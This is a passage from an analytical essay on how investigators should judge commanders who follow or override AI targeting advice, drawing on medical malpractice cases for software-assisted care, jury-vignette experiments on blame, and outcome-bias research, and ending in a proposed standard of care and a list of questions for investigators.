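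The scheme works better for advice about treatment than for advice about facts. Doctors have a usual drug for migraine, but only a usual way of finding out whether a scan shows a bleed. Whether a building is a clinic is also a question of fact, so in a targeting cell "standard care" has to mean the verification a careful officer would carry out without the software. The clinic commander would then be safe if she had done all of it, whatever score the software gave. But using software to confirm a decision assumes that the person already had a view, and the clinic was on the commander's list only because the software put it there.

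### Clinicians who relied on software or missed its warning

Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries linked to AI or other software, some of them outside medicine. The medical cases concerned software used to manage care or resources, software that clinicians consulted, and software inside devices. Patients struggled when they could not identify a specific defect, because showing that a program had made an error was not enough. Courts did not appear to treat AI differently from ordinary software.

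Joshua Sampson was 29, looked healthy, and wanted to know whether he had inherited the heart defect that killed his father. According to the Alabama Supreme Court's opinion in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (Justia), a clinic in Alabama gave him up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, a Texas company whose software sorted them into normal and abnormal. The resulting report listed his heart scan as normal. A nurse practitioner went through the report with him and told him, in substance, that he was healthy. He died 17 days later of an inherited heart condition.

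Nobody looked at the images from Sampson's heart ultrasound before he died. The software received only the measurements that the clinic's staff took from the images. A cardiologist testifying for Sampson's widow said the clinic should never have used the program on her husband because it was built to screen people in their fifties. He did not blame the software. An army makes the same mistake if it takes a system tested around military bases and uses it in a residential district.

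The Supreme Court revived the negligence claim against the two doctors in 2023 on procedural grounds, because the trial judge had dismissed it without a request from the doctors. Mello and Guha write that the case went forward on the allegation that the doctors should have scrutinised the output or reached the right answer themselves. This fairly summarises what the widow alleged, but the court did not decide whether she was right.

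The court decided that HeartWise was not liable for negligence. HeartWise's licence left "final decision-making authority" with the clinic, and the widow had alleged errors of diagnosis and interpretation, which were the doctors' job. A company that sells targeting software could use the same defence. The more firmly a contract or policy assigns the decision to a human, the easier it is for the supplier to argue that the human made the mistake. HeartWise still had to face a fraud claim over its advertising, because the court found enough evidence that Sampson had relied on the company's website.

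In a New Jersey case, a doctor prescribed phendimetrazine and liothyronine together for weight loss, and his patient, Mrs. Skounakis, died of a blocked coronary artery. Her husband sued the doctor and the company whose software had allegedly endorsed the combination. Weiss (2018), a lawyer at Holland & Knight, reports that the trial judge dismissed both claims after excluding the husband's expert witness, and that an appeal court reversed the decision. Because the appeal decision was about the expert, it did not settle how far a doctor may trust a program.

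There is even less case law on clinicians who ignored a correct warning. Mello and Guha describe three kinds of medical case, and this is not among them. The closest decision is about a pharmacy. On each visit, Heidi Happel told Wal-Mart's pharmacy staff that she was allergic to aspirin and similar drugs, and they recorded this in their computer. In August 1993, the pharmacy filled her prescription for ketorolac, a painkiller that is dangerous for people with that allergy. She said that nobody warned her and that she went into anaphylactic shock. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that a pharmacy that collects allergy information "must also warn of known contraindications", as quoted in Drug Topics, and sent the case back for trial.

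By that reasoning, an organisation that records a danger must get the record to the person who needs it. At Minab, a surveillance tool had reportedly detected changes at the school, but its findings never reached the target database. Applied strictly, though, the Illinois rule would let a pharmacy avoid the duty by not asking about allergies. An armed force could not avoid its duty this way, because the law of war requires it to do everything feasible to verify a target, whether or not it has started to collect information about the site.

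### Hospitals that configured or failed to maintain the software

On 5 April 2016, at a hospital in Virginia, surgeon Alexandria Booth removed the gall bladder of Michael Taylor, a 25-year-old man with sleep apnoea. She ordered continuous monitoring of his blood oxygen. According to the Fourth Circuit's *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), a federal appeal ruling, Booth entered the order at 4:34 p.m. in software made by Cerner and chose "once" from a menu. The software then set the start time to 10:00 the next morning, a default the hospital had chosen to fit its pharmacy's schedule. The entry screen still showed 4:34 p.m.

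The correct start time appeared on a second screen, at the bottom of a list of 30 orders that Booth had to sign. She had to scroll through several screens to read the whole list, but the software let her sign all 30 orders at once, and she did not see the time. The nurses missed a check due at about 9:00 a.m. At about 10:30, Booth found Taylor unresponsive, with brain damage from lack of oxygen.

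Taylor's grandmother sued the hospital and Booth's employer, which settled, so no court decided whether signing 30 orders unread was negligent. Almost the same question arises when a commander approves a batch of targets without opening the entries. The grandmother also sued Cerner for $50 million. A trial judge dismissed that claim, partly because her experts had not ruled out the hospital, the surgeon and the nurses as causes of the injury.

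The appeal judges disagreed, two to one, and sent the claim to trial. Under Virginia law, an injury can have several causes, and each careless party is liable. Someone else's negligence would clear Cerner only if Cerner showed that its own conduct had not contributed at all. The software had federal certification for its safety-related design, but the judges held that a jury could still find that it fell short of industry standards. An investigator should likewise not assume that official approval makes a targeting display safe to use. The decision is unpublished, so it does not bind other courts, and it establishes only that a jury could have found against Cerner.

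Other claims concern maintenance and human error in setting up equipment. In Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta, patients alleged that the hospital had failed to update the software on a surgical microscope. In Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic, someone made a mistake while reprogramming an infusion pump, which then delivered a lethal dose of morphine. The suit named physicians, a technician and the clinic. Mello and Guha explain that the Ambrose plaintiffs could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice because the software handled administrative functions. A late update is easier for a jury to judge than a diagnosis, and the same is true of an army's failure to keep a target database up to date.

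A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong. It can also be directly at fault, for example if it hires an incompetent doctor without checking their record. Some lawyers would extend that duty to software, requiring hospitals to investigate a system's past errors before buying it and review its performance afterwards. Courts have yet to settle how much a hospital must investigate. In Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital, a case about defective jaw implants, the New Mexico Court of Appeals declined to decide whether hospitals had to research the safety of the devices that their surgeons chose. The judges doubted the value of such a duty if each hospital would only repeat the federal regulator's work with less data.

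That objection is weaker for an armed force, which may be the only organisation that knows how its targeting software performs in a particular war. It is also weaker for the many medical AI tools that no regulator reviews before hospitals buy them. Mello and Guha recommend that hospitals use their bargaining power. A contract can require the developer to disclose how it validated the system and to pay for errors in the output, while the hospital pays for misuse.

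### Few rulings on modern AI

None of these decisions concerns a modern machine-learning system. HeartWise compared measurements with fixed protocols, and Cerner's program passed on orders. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, states in its *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* that Bolam and Bolitho still apply and that no relevant case law has yet clarified the standard of care for AI tools. A 2026 American survey, HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, finds that no clear framework has emerged for claims against AI developers. Many claims settle, and injury suits can take years to reach a ruling, so the lack of decisions is weak evidence of how often AI causes harm.

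*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 article reporting that NHS Resolution has received its first claims in which AI may have been a factor. HSJ (2026), a British health-service magazine, counted eight complaints to the General Medical Council about doctors' use of AI in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026. The council closed six of the 2025 complaints at the first stage and investigated the other two. Under its guidance, doctors are responsible for the decisions they take when using AI.

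Legislators have moved faster than courts in some places. Since September 2025, Texas has allowed clinicians to use AI in diagnosis if they review the records it produces and tell their patients. Since January 2026, California has barred people who develop or use AI from arguing as a defense in lawsuits that the system caused the harm autonomously. California's rule is worth copying in military inquiries, where people may also be tempted to blame the software.

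A rule requiring review does not guarantee careful review. Fortune (2025) reported that an AI tool produced false diagnoses for a British patient, which ended up in the patient's records. Clinicians were supposed to check the output first, but the practice apparently failed to deal with the errors. Staff in a targeting cell can likewise press an approval button without checking the AI's advice carefully.

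Doctors disagree about how much liability they should bear. Medical Economics (2025) describes focus groups in which 18 American and European surgeons generally accepted final responsibility, though some wanted to share it with others if they had followed the AI's instructions properly. The Medical Protection Society, which represents doctors facing claims, argues that a doctor should not automatically absorb liability when a tool that someone else developed or supplied contributes to the harm (eWeek, *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*). These positions are compatible if investigators ask what the doctor could have noticed as well as who made the final decision.

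### What military investigators can borrow

A doctor has to check software's output as she would any other test result. NHS Resolution expects disputes about whether a clinician relied on AI appropriately or failed to use her own judgment, whether she followed the training and regulatory approval, and whether she disregarded known limitations. An investigator could ask the commander in the clinic case much the same questions. She may have followed her training and known of no fault in the system, but she approved the strike without opening an image that was one click away. The duty to check has limits, since a doctor in an emergency may have to act on one test, and a commander under fire can claim the same allowance.

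Institutions also have duties in both fields. Taylor's hospital set the default that delayed his monitoring, and his surgeon may not have known about it. A headquarters may choose the score above which a building appears on the target list, or leave outdated entries in the database. If the commander had no way to know this, the investigator should examine the conduct of the people responsible.

The military should also adopt the written reason recommended in medicine. NHS Resolution advises organisations to record which version of an AI tool was in use, how clinicians considered its output, and why they followed or overrode it. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the reason should not simply be that the system gave that answer. The clinic commander might have written "vehicles and aerial in one image, second image not opened", which would have taken a few seconds and might have made her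 open the second image. AJMC's *AI in Radiology* (2026) also stresses careful documentation when discussing mock jurors who were more sympathetic to a radiologist who had read a scan both with and without AI.

A written reason can become a formality. An officer who approves 80 targets in a shift may paste the same sentence into every entry. Short notes are still useful, because an investigator who found 80 identical ones would learn a lot about how she was working. The armed force could require longer notes only for the decisions that most need them, such as strikes on buildings normally used by civilians or approvals where the officer overrides a warning.

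### Where the analogy fails

Medicine has settled practices that the military lacks. Thousands of doctors treat migraines, publish their results and can testify about what competent colleagues do. Even so, the surgeons in the focus groups did not think AI was part of the standard of care yet. Far fewer officers have approved strikes with AI advice, much of their work is secret, and different units may have developed different habits. An investigator who asked about customary practice might learn only what one headquarters did. The reasonable-care approach of the 2024 restatement is therefore more useful than the older test of custom.

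Investigators also cannot expect the evidence that a civil lawsuit produces. In the Cerner case, the grandmother's lawyers cited a 2009 complaint from a doctor elsewhere whose medication order had also slipped to the next day. The company had responded by making the start time brighter on that hospital's screens. The complaint helped persuade the judges that a jury could find Cerner knew of the danger. Lawyers in a malpractice suit can demand internal documents and question the engineers under oath. Settlements and confidentiality rules can still hide much of the evidence, but Minab's families have far less access to it. The Pentagon has kept its own report secret, and the rule that shields combat activities from negligence suits would probably end a case before the families obtained any documents. A military inquiry needs its own power to obtain error reports from other units and from the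 supplier.

A patient can normally refuse treatment. The surgeons thought that patients should know when AI is involved, particularly if following or rejecting its advice could change the result. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* lists failure to obtain informed consent as a possible ground for a lawsuit over AI. A patient may reasonably accept a tool that errs in 2% of cases if doctors without it err in 4%, because she benefits from the lower error rate. Nobody asked the people in the clinic, and they gained nothing from the strike. An armed force can argue that better software spares civilians overall, but it cannot claim that these civilians agreed to the remaining risk.

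A finding of negligence also has different consequences for a doctor and an officer. NHS Resolution's schemes pay clinical negligence claims even when staff used AI in ways their employer had not approved, although they do not cover the defence of criminal charges for gross negligence. A court can therefore compensate an injured patient without ruining the doctor, whereas the clinic commander could go to prison for dereliction through neglect. Malpractice law compensates for harm, so a doctor who takes a foolish risk but harms no one owes no damages, while an officer can be guilty of dereliction of duty even if no harm results.

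Unlike a disease, an enemy may try to fool the software and the person using it. Medical software can get worse as patients and treatments change, but a hospital can compare the software's recent results with earlier ones and expect the errors to follow some pattern. An enemy who learns that targeting software looks for aerials can put one on a clinic, or can park a rocket crew's vehicles outside a school and leave. The error rate from last month's tests may then be a poor guide to the software's current accuracy. Deception can excuse a commander if it would have fooled a careful officer who had made every feasible check. The risk of deception is also a reason to require a second source that would be hard for the enemy to fake, such as a call to someone who knows the building.

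## Experiments on how people judge fault

Because courts have ruled on so few cases involving modern AI, researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors in invented ones. Participants read a vignette, a short account of a decision that went wrong. The researchers randomly assign them versions that differ in a detail or two, such as whether a doctor accepted the software's advice, and compare the verdicts. Officers on an investigating board may react to the same details.

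### Doctors who accepted or rejected advice

In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues gave a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults a case about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large. Her doctor accepted the recommendation or chose the other dose, and in every version the treatment harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, which is almost the same question as the reasonable-commander test. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 US adults, and added 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts.

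The table shows the average ratings. A higher number means that participants found the decision more reasonable.

| Software recommended | Doctor | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |

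The patient was harmed in every scenario, so the advice was wrong when the doctor accepted it and right when she rejected it. Participants were more forgiving of doctors who followed wrong advice than of those who rejected right advice. They were harshest on the doctor who rejected a standard recommendation, since she had gone against both the software and normal practice. When the software recommended the unusual dose, participants in both American samples judged the doctor no more harshly for accepting it than for rejecting it, although normal practice favoured rejecting it.

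The pattern appeared again in the second experiment, but it was much weaker. Among US adults, the gap between the best- and worst-rated decisions fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. Opinions about AI may have changed in three years, or the two samples may have differed in other ways. Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of the people who finished their survey, mostly for failing comprehension questions, but the results were similar with everyone included.

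The German doctors were more lenient than the American public, by 0.67 points on average. Nationality does not explain this, because the German public was slightly stricter than the American public. The doctors may have understood better how hard the choice was, or they may have been protecting a colleague. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and either could also apply to an officer judging a fellow officer.

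A board that shared the jurors' attitude could be too lenient with the clinic commander, because the doctor in the vignette had reviewed the patient's file before accepting the advice, whereas the commander had not opened the second image.

### Radiologists who disagreed with the software

In a 2025 experiment, a Brown University team led by Grayson Baird and Michael Bernstein asked people whether a radiologist who missed something on a scan had met the duty of care. The radiologist had missed a brain bleed in the case given to 652 participants and a cancer in the case given to 682 others. Some participants read nothing about AI, some learned that AI software had also missed the problem, and others that it had found the problem. Two more groups also learned the software's error rate. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of participants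 who sided with the patient.

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

People judged the radiologist considerably more harshly when the software had found the bleed, but not significantly more leniently when the software had missed it too. The same pattern would count against a commander who dismissed a correct warning. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect", and that telling them its error rates corrects this.

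Error rates can also mislead. If one scan in 100 shows a bleed, a program that cleared every scan without examining it would be wrong about 1% of the scans it cleared. The 1% figure doesn't show that a missed bleed was hard to see, although participants may have thought it did. A radiologist who knows that half of a program's alarms are false still has a strong reason to look again, because the other half are real. Similarly, a commander who dismissed a warning that a building was a clinic, from a system with the same record, would be accepting an even chance that it was one, unless she had other evidence.

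A 2026 experiment tested whether a radiologist's working method affected how people judged his fault. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who overrode a correct AI alarm and missed a brain bleed. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care when he had read the scan once, after seeing the alarm, compared with 53% when he had read it both before and after the alarm.

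AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports the idea that jurors may see a single reading as passive deference to the machine. That explanation is odd, because the radiologist who read once had rejected the machine's finding. Participants may have thought that two readings showed more care than one, or they may have valued a view formed without the software. Nobody can tell which from this experiment, because the radiologist who read twice was also the only one who had looked at the images before the software flagged them.

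In a targeting cell, if the independent first look reduces blame, the display should show a commander the images before the score. If the number of looks reduces blame, she could open the same image twice and gain some protection without learning anything. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the software had also missed the problem. That situation is closer to the clinic case.

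### How the outcome changes the judgment

Every patient in these vignettes came to harm, so the experiments cannot show how much the harm itself affected the verdicts, but older research on outcome bias has measured how the severity of harm affects such judgments. In 1991 Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to review the anaesthetic care in 21 real cases that had ended in injury. For each case they wrote a second version, identical except for the severity of the injury, and each reviewer saw only one of the two. When they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. Changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28 points.

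The reviewers could be defended, because a bad result is sometimes evidence of carelessness, and a reviewer with an incomplete record might reasonably suspect that a permanent injury had followed a worse mistake. In a 1988 test of a version of this defence, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey told participants the odds that a medical decision would succeed, so the result gave no further information about whether it had been a good bet. People still rated the decision, and the person who made it, more favourably when it turned out well.

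Knowing the outcome also makes the danger seem more obvious than it was. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, some participants decided in advance whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Others learned that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, and most of them found the city negligent. Telling participants to guard against hindsight made no significant difference. In 2023 Markus Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń reported ten experiments with 2,043 participants, in which people who learned of a harmful outcome thought the harm had been more probable beforehand and so judged the person more negligent. Only some of the three methods the researchers tried reduced this effect.

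The reasonable-commander test already rules out hindsight, but these experiments suggest that an investigator told to ignore the eleven deaths at the clinic will still be influenced by them.

### Whether experts share an idea of reasonableness

The reasonable-commander test assumes that experienced people roughly agree about which decisions are acceptable. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption for judgments of proportionality. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the study surveyed 289 academic experts in law and ethics from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. Participants read two wartime scenarios and judged how much harm to civilians would be legitimate.

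The researchers tested whether people agreed with one another, responded to relevant facts, and resisted bias. Unlike the public, experts and officers responded sensibly to the relevant facts and understood the principle in the abstract. But neither group came reasonably close to agreeing on how many deaths would be too many. Among both academics and officers, levels of agreement also differed between Americans and non-Americans. Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers did, though answers to written scenarios are not evidence of how either army behaves in war.

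Politics may account for some of the disagreement among ordinary people. PsyPost's *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (2026) reports experiments in which Israelis and Americans gave the highest number of unintended civilian deaths they would accept in a strike on an enemy headquarters. Their answers varied with their ideology.

Suppose five officers would accept at most 0, 5, 15, 40 and 100 civilian deaths in an attack on the same headquarters (invented numbers). Two of them would approve of a commander who attacked expecting 20 deaths. If one of the five investigates her alone, the finding depends on which one the army appoints. If the army instead clears her whenever any experienced officer would have agreed with the attack, it will clear almost everybody.

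*In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical article about these findings, doubts that experts can give commanders practical guidance and proposes looking at proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on a person's character and attitudes. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute would instead focus on the steps a force took before the attack and how it investigated the harm afterwards. Cohen's proposal is easier to use in an inquiry, because a log can show whether a commander asked for an estimate of civilian harm but not whether she was compassionate.

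Officers would probably find it easier to agree that the commander in the clinic case should have opened the second image than to agree on how many civilian lives a command post is worth. Nobody has tested this, and research on hospital deaths gives reason for caution. In 2001 Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer reported that when one doctor thought a death had probably or definitely been preventable, the next reviewer agreed only 16% of the time and was slightly more likely to call the death definitely not preventable.

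### Blame for soldiers who used AI

No published experiment appears to have compared blame for a soldier who followed AI advice with blame for one who overrode it. The closest studies are about machines that make decisions themselves, or about advice outside the military.

Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three survey experiments with a representative sample of the US public. They varied how much control a human or a machine had over a drone that killed civilians by mistake. People blamed the operator less as the machine gained autonomy. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports a related result from 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. These participants read about a general who sent out an aircraft whose human or AI pilot bombed surrendering soldiers. They were willing to hold the AI responsible and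 partly excused the humans involved.

Other studies have had different results. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 people, using medical, driving and military cases in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, and the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that people held a human worker more responsible when the worker's teammate was an AI than when it was another person. It tests whether perceived autonomy explains this.

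These results are compatible if people mainly blame whoever they think was in control. People would then tend to blame commanders who use decision-support software, because they always have formal control, even if they have only four minutes and one score to go on. Someone reading about the clinic strike could blame the commander because she approved it, without considering how little time and information she had.

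AI advice may not excuse a person any more than human advice does. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged people who had acted selfishly on advice. They assigned slightly more responsibility to human advisers than to AI advisers (average scores of 37.8 and 35.7), but the source of the advice did not change how severely they punished the person who took it.

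There is a little evidence about overriding AI advice. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a drone experiment in which a pilot had to choose between launching a strike that could kill a child and cancelling it at the risk of a terrorist attack. Participants blamed the human pilot far more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. The result for human pilots runs against the usual finding that people excuse inaction more readily than action. If officers react the same way, a commander who rejects a recommended target could face harsher criticism than the law of war justifies.

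In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to the blame people want to put on AI. Each of their 199 US participants judged two of four invented accidents involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping and a deletion of business data. They divided 100 points of fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the points again.

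One participant had given the victim 10 points, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. Dividing the AI's points among the other three in proportion to their shares would have produced about 12, 47 and 41. The participant instead settled on 25, 30 and 45, giving the victim and the user more fault and the company less. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user. In 26 of 95, they received more than a proportional share. In a targeting cell, the operator is the user, and an investigator who thinks the software was mainly to blame could unintentionally shift its share to the operator.

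Nguyen and colleagues also found that people agree much more on which party is more at fault than on how much fault each party bears. When participants judged that one party had a greater duty or ability to prevent the harm than another, they gave that party at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. When they judged two parties alike in duty and ability, they rated their fault within ten points of each other only 37% of the time. Asking which officers could have prevented a strike, and by what step, should therefore give more consistent answers than asking for percentages of blame.

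### What a vignette leaves out

Participants in vignette experiments are given facts that an inquiry may take months to establish. They know that the doctor read the scan once, whereas an investigator may have to work that out from incomplete logs and memories. Online participants also usually decide alone and without consequences. They hear no rival experts and do not have to defend their view to other jurors. Discussion might correct some errors or reinforce them.

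The size of an effect can also vary widely with the case described. Telling people that half of the alarms were false reduced verdicts against the radiologist by 24 percentage points in the brain-bleed case and by six in the cancer case. Neither number is a sound basis for predicting what a military board would do. The direction of an effect is more reliable where several experiments agree, as they do on the effect of rejecting a standard recommendation. All of this evidence concerns people judging decisions after something went wrong, and most of it comes from medicine.

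### Procedures that would reduce the bias

The most useful change would be to have people who do not know the outcome judge whether the decision was careless. One officer would collect all the evidence, including what happened at the clinic, and prepare a file that ends at the moment of approval, with the target entry, the images, the messages and the time available. Assessors outside the unit would then say what they would have checked and whether it was reasonable to approve the strike without those checks. Others could decide separately whether any carelessness caused the deaths, since that requires knowing the outcome.

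An assessor who receives a single file will guess that something went wrong. The officer could therefore mix it with nine files on approvals by other commanders in the same unit, including approvals of strikes that hit genuine targets. If the assessors criticise eight of the ten because nobody opened the second image, the fault lies largely in how the unit worked. If they criticise only the clinic file, the commander's conduct stands out. This takes more of the assessors' time, but they could reuse the same nine files in later inquiries.

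Several assessors should write down their conclusions before they talk to one another. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. The benefit disappears if knowing about the deaths biases all three in the same direction. Extra assessors also can't settle a disagreement about values, such as how many deaths a headquarters is worth. The report should then state how the assessors split, because an average would hide the disagreement.

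Assessors also need the software's error rate, preferably as a count of how many earlier flags in the district were right. They should know which figures the commander had, because an error rate that engineers calculated after the strike cannot make it unreasonable for her to have trusted the score of 91.

Some strikes, such as the one on the Minab school, are too well known for this method because any officer would recognise the file. An investigator could still show assessors entries for other sites whose fate they do not know, and ask whether it was reasonable to waive the warnings for the whole target list.

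## A standard of care for AI-advised military decisions

Officers who review a strike without knowing its outcome still need a standard for judging the decision. The law gives them the reasonable-commander test, but few armies have explained what a reasonable commander does with AI advice. Lawyers and officers have proposed parts of an answer, which an investigator could combine into one standard of care. Under it, anyone who follows or overrides AI advice must make the checks that a competent person in the same post would make with the same information and time. The amount of checking required depends on how much reason the person has to trust the advice and how much harm a mistake would do. The people who choose, test and configure the software, and those who set the pace of work, must make these checks possible.

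### What others have proposed

The most detailed proposed procedures are in the Australian officer's article in The Cove about a 90-second strike decision. Before a strike, the operator would read out the recommendation, its score, the name of the model and any doubts about the data, and the commander would acknowledge each item. Staff would flag a recommendation if an ally had supplied it, if engineers had recently updated the model, or if nobody knew where its training data came from. A flagged strike could still go ahead, but the unit would have to keep a fuller record. If the expected civilian harm passed a set level, a second officer would also have to approve the strike within a fixed time limit. The legal officer would ask five questions. The first is whether the target is lawful on evidence that the unit holds independently of the AI, and the last is "If you had ten more seconds,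 what would you ask before authorisation?"

Asking about independent evidence is the most useful of these safeguards. The commander in the clinic case would have had to answer that she had none, because the image she looked at came with the software's entry. Reading the score aloud is weaker protection, since she could do that without knowing what it measures.

Dorsey warns that commanders who use such software may leave parts of the judgment to it and gradually lose the skill to judge for themselves. She recommends training throughout a system's life to counter this, along with safeguards that keep proportionality a matter of human judgment. An investigator cannot see how hard a commander thought, but can find out whether the army ever made the commander assess targets without the software or gave her exercises with planted errors. If it did neither, and she accepted a wrong answer too easily,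 the people who trained her share the fault.

Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, extend the duty of care to the people who build the system. They want planners to identify the legal requirements before design begins, designers to make the system's reasoning open to audit, and developers to test it against those requirements. They also want a new legal review when people start using a system for a new purpose. Maven, for example, began as a tool for analysing video, and its operators later adapted it for targeting.

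*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) points out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes systems that are not weapons, so software that only nominates targets can fall outside it. An investigator may therefore find that nobody broke a rule by skipping the review, and should then ask whether a careful force would have skipped it.

Care also has to continue after an army starts using the system. In 2017 the law professor Peter Margulies called this "dynamic diligence" in the context of autonomous weapons. He wanted commanders with technical knowledge to keep adjusting how people and machines work together, reassess each system regularly, limit the conditions in which it operates, and insist on outputs that people can interpret. Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, similarly expects commanders to understand a system's limits, restrict the time and area in which it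 operates, and investigate when it does something unexpected. With decision-support software, commanders should investigate in the same way when staff reject a target the software nominated. If staff rejected three nominated clinics in a week, a diligent commander would stop approving similar buildings until someone had found out why the software nominated them.

A state can take steps to show that it acted reasonably, and because it holds the records, it should have to prove that it took them. It can train the system on enough good data, test it in realistic conditions, review its legality, hire friendly hackers to attack it, and try it against an opposing AI system. After a serious error, it can withdraw and retest the system. These steps matter most for a system that could start a war by mistaking an innocent act for an attack, and no army could repeat all of them for every update to a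 targeting program. But an enemy may try to corrupt or deceive a targeting program too, and ordinary accuracy tests will not show how easily the enemy could succeed.

Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, reject this gradual approach. They call on states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until international rules exist, because they do not want software to become the primary basis for life-and-death decisions. The standard of care partly meets their concern, since a commander whose only evidence was a software recommendation would usually have to hold fire. It would not satisfy them, but armies already use these systems, and investigators need a way to judge past strikes.

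Civil aviation has the most developed approach to handling mistakes, which it calls a "just culture". Under a 2014 EU regulation, this means employers do not punish staff for actions in line with their experience and training, but do not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Ordinary carelessness by a trained person does not fit clearly into either category, but under US military law it can be dereliction of duty.

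Investigators can use both approaches if they separate the finding from the consequence. They would use the ordinary standard to decide whether the commander was negligent. For ordinary negligence, they would recommend retraining or a reprimand. They would recommend prosecution only if she was grossly negligent or reckless, or tried to hide what she had done. This would be more lenient than Article 92, but prosecutors already have discretion not to bring a charge.

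### Questions for the investigator

DiNapoli argues that it is not enough to ask whether there was a "human in the loop", because the phrase sets no minimum for how much the human must contribute and ignores the people who shaped the system earlier. He proposes that control is meaningful if a person can understand and shape the outcome. An investigator can break that idea into questions, and should take them in this order:

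1. What did the system show this person, and what could they have opened but did not?
2. What did they know about the system's limits, and what should they have known?
3. What could they have checked in the time available, and which of those checks used a source independent of the software?
4. What did they decide, and what reasons did they have at the time?
5. What did they record, and when did they record it?
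6. What had more senior commanders decided about time limits, staffing, data and the score that puts a building on the list?
7. What had trainers taught this person about recognising and rejecting wrong advice?
8. What did the testers and the supplier know about the system's errors, and whom did they tell?
9. Would the missing check, or the missing warning, have prevented the harm?

Asking the questions in this order keeps the investigator from starting with the deaths and looking for someone to blame. An assessor who does not know the outcome can answer every question except the last. The order also prevents unfair criticism, since nobody can say what the clinic commander should have checked until the investigator has established what was on her screen.

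The second question covers what her unit told her and what she should have asked. If she asked about the software's accuracy and got a reassuring but false answer, the fault lies with whoever gave it.

For the sixth question, the investigator can compare what each commander did with the routine upkeep that Captain Ezekannagha recommends, writing for the Lieber Institute. She wants units to check databases on a schedule and specify who may change no-strike lists and the settings used to estimate civilian harm. If any operator could alter those settings, a careful commander might have relied on an estimate that someone had changed an hour earlier. She also wants operators to be able to edit what the system proposes, because otherwise the system makes the decision even when a person signs it.

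A supplier must do what the contract and the army's instructions require and report any dangers it knows about. The army therefore has to tell suppliers early and in detail what the law requires of the product. Assaad and Dorsey would make proof of compliance a condition of purchase. If the army never asked how the system performed on clinics, the supplier's failure to tell it is easier to excuse, unless the supplier's engineers had seen the errors.

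The answers show where the commander's conduct falls on the scale from honest mistake to recklessness. If a quota, a broken display or poor training made the missing check impossible, the investigator should ask the person responsible for that problem the same questions.

### The same standard for following and overriding

The table applies these questions to four cases, in which the advice was right or wrong and the commander followed or overrode it. In each row, the result would have been the same whether the commander was careful or careless.

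| What happened | A careful commander | A careless commander |
|---|---|---|
| She followed wrong advice and hit a clinic | She opened every image, asked how old the data were, and found nothing that suggested a clinic | She approved without opening the second image |
| She overrode a correct warning and hit a clinic | That morning's footage showed a rocket crew firing from the building, and a fresh look showed no sign of patients | She assumed that it was another false alarm |
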